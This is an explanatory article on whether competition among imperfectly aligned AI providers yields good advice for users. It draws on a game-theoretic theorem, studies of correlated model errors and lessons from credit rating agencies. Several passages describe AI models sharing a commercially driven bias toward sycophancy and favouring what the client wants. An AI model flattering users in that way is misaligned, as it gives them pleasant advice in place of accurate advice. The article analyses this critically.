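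That works only if the doctor has to prescribe one of the three drugs. If some patients need no drug, the companies' rivalry still removes the bias over which drug to prescribe, but the mixture favours prescribing something by b/3. Choosing the best constant halves this gap, leaving ε = b/6.

### Why a self-interested provider would give good advice

The version of the theorem with the fewest assumptions concerns a user who relies on only one provider. Each provider first fixes how its model will behave, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user then works out how well she would do on average with each model and picks the best. The market is in equilibrium when no provider can get a result it prefers by changing its own model while the others stay the same.

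Let V be the user's average payoff from a provider that shares her goals exactly, and let N be her payoff in equilibrium. The theorem is that N is at least V − 2ε. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Any provider could release the model that a perfectly aligned provider would have released. The user would switch to it, since V is higher than N.
2. The market is in equilibrium, so no provider gains by doing this. Each provider must value the outcome of aligned advice no more than the present outcome.
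3. If that is true of every provider, it is also true of any weighted mixture of their goals, including the mixture that is close to the user's.
4. That mixture is worth at least V − c − ε under aligned advice and at most N − c + ε at present. Therefore V − c − ε ≤ N − c + ε, which rearranges to N ≥ V − 2ε and contradicts the starting assumption.

If ε = 0, whenever a user gets poor advice, at least one provider would also prefer her to get better advice and can win her over by supplying it. This holds even if no provider is honest by nature.

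Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults every provider before acting. This result needs a further assumption, which holds if one aligned adviser could tell her enough to identify her best action.

### Opposed and shared biases

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on whether the providers are biased in different directions. Suppose an investor is offered a series of bonds, half of which would each earn her $20 and half of which would each lose her $6. Her advisers care about her results, but some also gain $10 whenever she buys a bond, and others lose $10.

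| Outcome | Investor | Adviser who gains from a sale | Adviser who loses from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys a good bond | +$20 | +$30 | +$10 |
| She buys a bad bond | −$6 | +$4 | −$16 |
| She buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With one adviser of each kind, an equal mixture of their goals matches the investor's goal exactly, so ε = 0. If the first adviser recommends every bond, the investor makes $7 a bond on average and the second adviser loses $3. The second adviser can offer her $10 a bond by recommending only the good ones. She switches to the second adviser, whose average result rises to $5.

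Now suppose both advisers gain from sales. If both recommend every bond, each averages $17. Either could win the investor by recommending only the good bonds, but its average would fall to $15, so neither does. She still follows the advice, because buying every bond is better than buying none, and she ends up $3 a bond worse off than with an aligned adviser.

More advisers of the same kind would not help. If every adviser values a purchase at least b more than the investor does, so does every mixture of their goals. The constant can at best split this error evenly, leaving the mixture at least b/2 too high when she buys and at least b/2 too low when she doesn't. So ε is at least b/2 for any weights that add up to one, and the theorem can't guarantee that she will lose less than b.

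The rating agencies resembled advisers who all gain from a sale. Moody's, S&P and Fitch earned their fees from deals that went ahead, and none earned more when investors stayed away. Investors who had bet against mortgage bonds gained from bad news, but they did not issue ratings.

AI developers fall somewhere between the two cases. Developers funded by rival advertisers would favor different products, and these biases could cancel. But every developer gains when users enjoy a conversation and come back. If agreeing with users achieves this, developers share a bias toward sycophancy, and adding more developers would not remove it.

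### What happens when being chosen brings in money

In the model, a provider's payoff depends only on what the user decides to do, so a provider she turns down gains or loses as much as it would if she had made the same decision on its advice. Real AI companies, however, also want users to choose them, because they earn money from subscriptions.

Adding a fee to the model strengthens the case for competition, as long as the user pays it and chooses well. In the example with two advisers who gain from sales, a fee of more than $2 a bond would make it profitable for one to depart from the other and recommend only the good bonds. The proof still holds, because a provider the user has not chosen now has an extra reason to offer better advice. The rating agencies also competed for fees, but the seller chose which agency to pay, so an agency could win business by being lenient.

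Much therefore depends on whether the user can recognize good advice before she commits to a provider. In the model, she knows how each provider's AI will behave and can calculate her average result. Collina and colleagues suggest that an employer might approximate this with a trial period before signing a contract. That could work for frequent tasks with quick results, such as programming, but it works much less well for rare disasters. If an assistant gives ruinous advice in one decision out of 500, a trial of 100 decisions has an 82% chance of including none of that advice. A user who can't tell accurate advice from pleasant advice may end up paying the provider whose advice is merely pleasant.

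The authors call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that the providers have reached an equilibrium, although finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games. It also assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything an adviser tells her, and that providers fix their models' behaviour in advance. The last assumption fits today's models better than ones that keep adapting from one conversation to the next.

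### Tests of the theorem's main condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect AI advisers can come close to a person's goals. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the user. Another model rewrote the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version. In a second experiment, the target was real people's average film ratings, and the advisers were 100 versions of a film-rating prompt.

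The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's in the moral test and about 71% lower in the film test. A simple average did poorly, and in the film test it was worse than the best single adviser. A third test compared nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of real respondents. Weighted mixtures of the models also came closer to individual people's answers than any one model did.

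These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts, but they are weaker evidence about a market. The 100 advisers were one model with different instructions, not products of companies with commercial interests. Most of the prompts were attempts to express the same values, which favours mixing because mixing helps when errors scatter around a target. The study also measured average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all the outcomes that matter.

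Another set of experiments simulated a market with up to six providers and a handful of possible facts and actions. Each provider began with the advice that suited it best. The providers then took turns offering advice that both they and the user preferred to what she was getting, until none could improve on it. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for the user. Her payoff never fell below the theorem's limit and was usually well above it, though in a few cases it matched the limit. Most of the simulated markets improved noticeably when a second provider joined. The simulations assume that the user can judge the providers correctly, so they test the theorem's math more than whether its assumptions are realistic.

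### Many users with different goals

One provider usually serves millions of people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and found that the result depends on whether providers can tailor their models to each user.

If they can, a similar guarantee holds for every user in every equilibrium. Each provider's goals must split into separate parts, one for each user, and some mixture of the parts concerning a given user must come close to that user's own goals. Only some of the providers have to meet this condition. The benchmark is also lower. It is the advice of an aligned provider that knows only what those providers all know.

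If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. In one version of the paper's counterexample, two providers know a fact that would help two users. The first provider gains 1/3 if user A acts correctly on the fact and 2/3 if user B does nothing. The second provider's gains are the same with the users swapped. A model that reveals the fact informs both users, so the first provider would get 1/3 by revealing it and 2/3 by withholding it. The second provider faces the same choice, so both withhold the fact.

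With tailored models, the first provider can tell A the fact and withhold it from B, while the second can do the opposite. Both users then learn the fact, so competition leaves them better off, but each provider gets 1/3 instead of 2/3.

Tailoring a model to each user has a drawback that the theorem doesn't cover. When everyone gets the same model, a user can learn from other people's bad experiences. She can learn less from them if her version is tailored to her, so it is harder to judge the provider in advance. A provider that knows her well can also more easily learn what she would like to hear.

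Collina and colleagues tested the condition for tailored models on the same kind of survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of the models fitted most groups fairly well, and adding models improved the fit, although some groups were still harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger under a stricter condition, which can restore the guarantee when everyone gets the same model.

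### How often AI models make the same mistake

Both versions of the theorem compare the user's result with what an aligned adviser could achieve using the providers' knowledge. If all the providers are wrong about the facts, the aligned adviser would be wrong too, so the guarantee does not protect the user from that error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the smaller collection, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. In the larger one, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

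Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three developers may therefore get advisers that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

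Models can agree on wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might both fall for the same trick question. But whether the models agree because of common training data or a misleading question makes no difference to someone relying on the advice, because in both cases the second model hasn't caught the first one's mistake.

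Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used AI models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Every employer may have been right to reject some of those applicants, so the gap doesn't measure error alone.

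*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter comparison that allowed for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models separately on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could have been chance. The samples are tiny, and Ding acknowledges that a few questions may have faulty answer keys.

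None of these models saw another's answer, so they could not have adjusted their answers towards each other, as S&P seems to have done with Moody's. Asking the same model again is no better a check. In the main part of Ding's study, GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### What a forecasting study can and cannot show

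Advisers are often most useful on questions that nobody can yet answer, and the reported correlation is higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to give probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the usual formula for correlated advisers, three such models are worth about 1.18 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro gives.

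This figure overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose several forecasters face a series of fair coin tosses, and each reports 50% plus or minus an independent random slip of about 15 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.92 even though they share no mistaken belief, because each toss puts them all about 50 points out in the same direction.

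Luck probably doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models' errors. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If luck accounted for all of the human error, the rest of the models' errors would still have a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would make three models worth about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough because the people may have had later news than the models, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

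On average, all three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points, much as a second rating did not correct optimism that both agencies shared.

People may share some of these errors. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus forecasters overestimated the likelihood of technology events by 25 points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Across five subject areas, the pattern of human bias closely resembled that of the models, which suggests that the models learned it from people, though five areas are too few to be confident about this.

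### Choosing advisers that fail differently

The most accurate models do not always make the best panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Leading commercial models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the correlation between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading commercial model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 0.07.

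Suppose the same correlations applied to numerical estimates, and the open-weight model's error variance was 1.5 times that of a leading model. Averaging two leading models would leave 71% of the error variance of one leading model alone. Averaging a leading model with the open-weight model would leave 67%, so the less accurate model would be the more useful second opinion.

A user could also look for models that write differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much one model's text helped a program compress another's. They also measured how often pairs of models failed together on ten sets of unrelated questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences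 in the texts' meaning had almost no effect. The least similar pairs still failed together more often than chance, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel built from such pairs gives better answers.

Average correlations can also hide how often every model is wrong at once. Suppose 3% of questions mislead every model, and on the rest each model errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.36, but all the models will be wrong together on at least 3% of questions, however many models the user adds.

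*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on 6 of 200 in another. The paper fitted a copula, the kind of formula used to rate CDOs, to the average correlation between the models' errors, and it makes the comparison with CDOs itself. The copula predicted far fewer questions that every model would get wrong than there were, even with only one model from each company. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few such questions.

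### Safeguards suggested by the rating case

The failures of the rating agencies suggest four precautions for anyone consulting several AI advisers. Some of these have better evidence than others that they would work for AI.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses in ratings | Evidence for AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| See every answer that anyone sought | Sellers could hide unfavourable ratings | Partly tested |
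| Ask each adviser before it knows the client's wish or a rival's answer | Agencies adjusted towards clients and each other | Indirect evidence only |
| Have someone without a stake in the verdict pay | Sellers, and some buyers, gained from high grades | Not tested in these studies |
| Keep a record of past errors | Investors could not tell which agency was reliable | Tested on questions with known answers |

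If readers see every answer, a client cannot show them only the most favourable one, but seeing every answer is less help in finding the truth. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, although some may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). By comparison, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Readers who see all the answers therefore need to check the reasons behind a dissenting one, not just count votes. The study did not test whether people can do that.

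Asking each adviser separately stops one from copying another, but Ding's results show that shared errors remain. Conlon and Schwardmann found that models tend to favour what the client wants, so hiding the client's wish is promising. Their result does not directly test concealment, however, because the user's first choice was sometimes right. A client could describe a plan without revealing whose it is, collect a first answer from every adviser, and only then show each adviser the others' answers and ask for criticism. Collina and colleagues mention asking other models to criticise a promising answer, but they did not test this.

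There is fairly good evidence that ratings depend on who pays for them. S&P's grades rose after it began charging companies. The payer must have no stake in the verdict, which rules out an insurer that needs high grades to reduce its capital requirement, or a manager who wants a plan approved. None of the AI studies compared the same assistant under different payers. Where no neutral payer exists, the theorem suggests adding an adviser whose owner would gain from the opposite verdict.

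A record of past errors is much easier to build for AI models than it was for rating agencies. A tester can quickly put thousands of questions with known answers to a model, whereas investors had to wait years for bonds to default. Those answers have to come from a source other than an AI model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. The record should also show which questions every adviser got wrong, since an average correlation can hide them.

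Such a record can still mislead. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as ones whose outcomes the models had probably already seen, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. Developers also replace their models often, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The rating agencies had a similar problem with CDOs, because they had earned their long record on corporate bonds.
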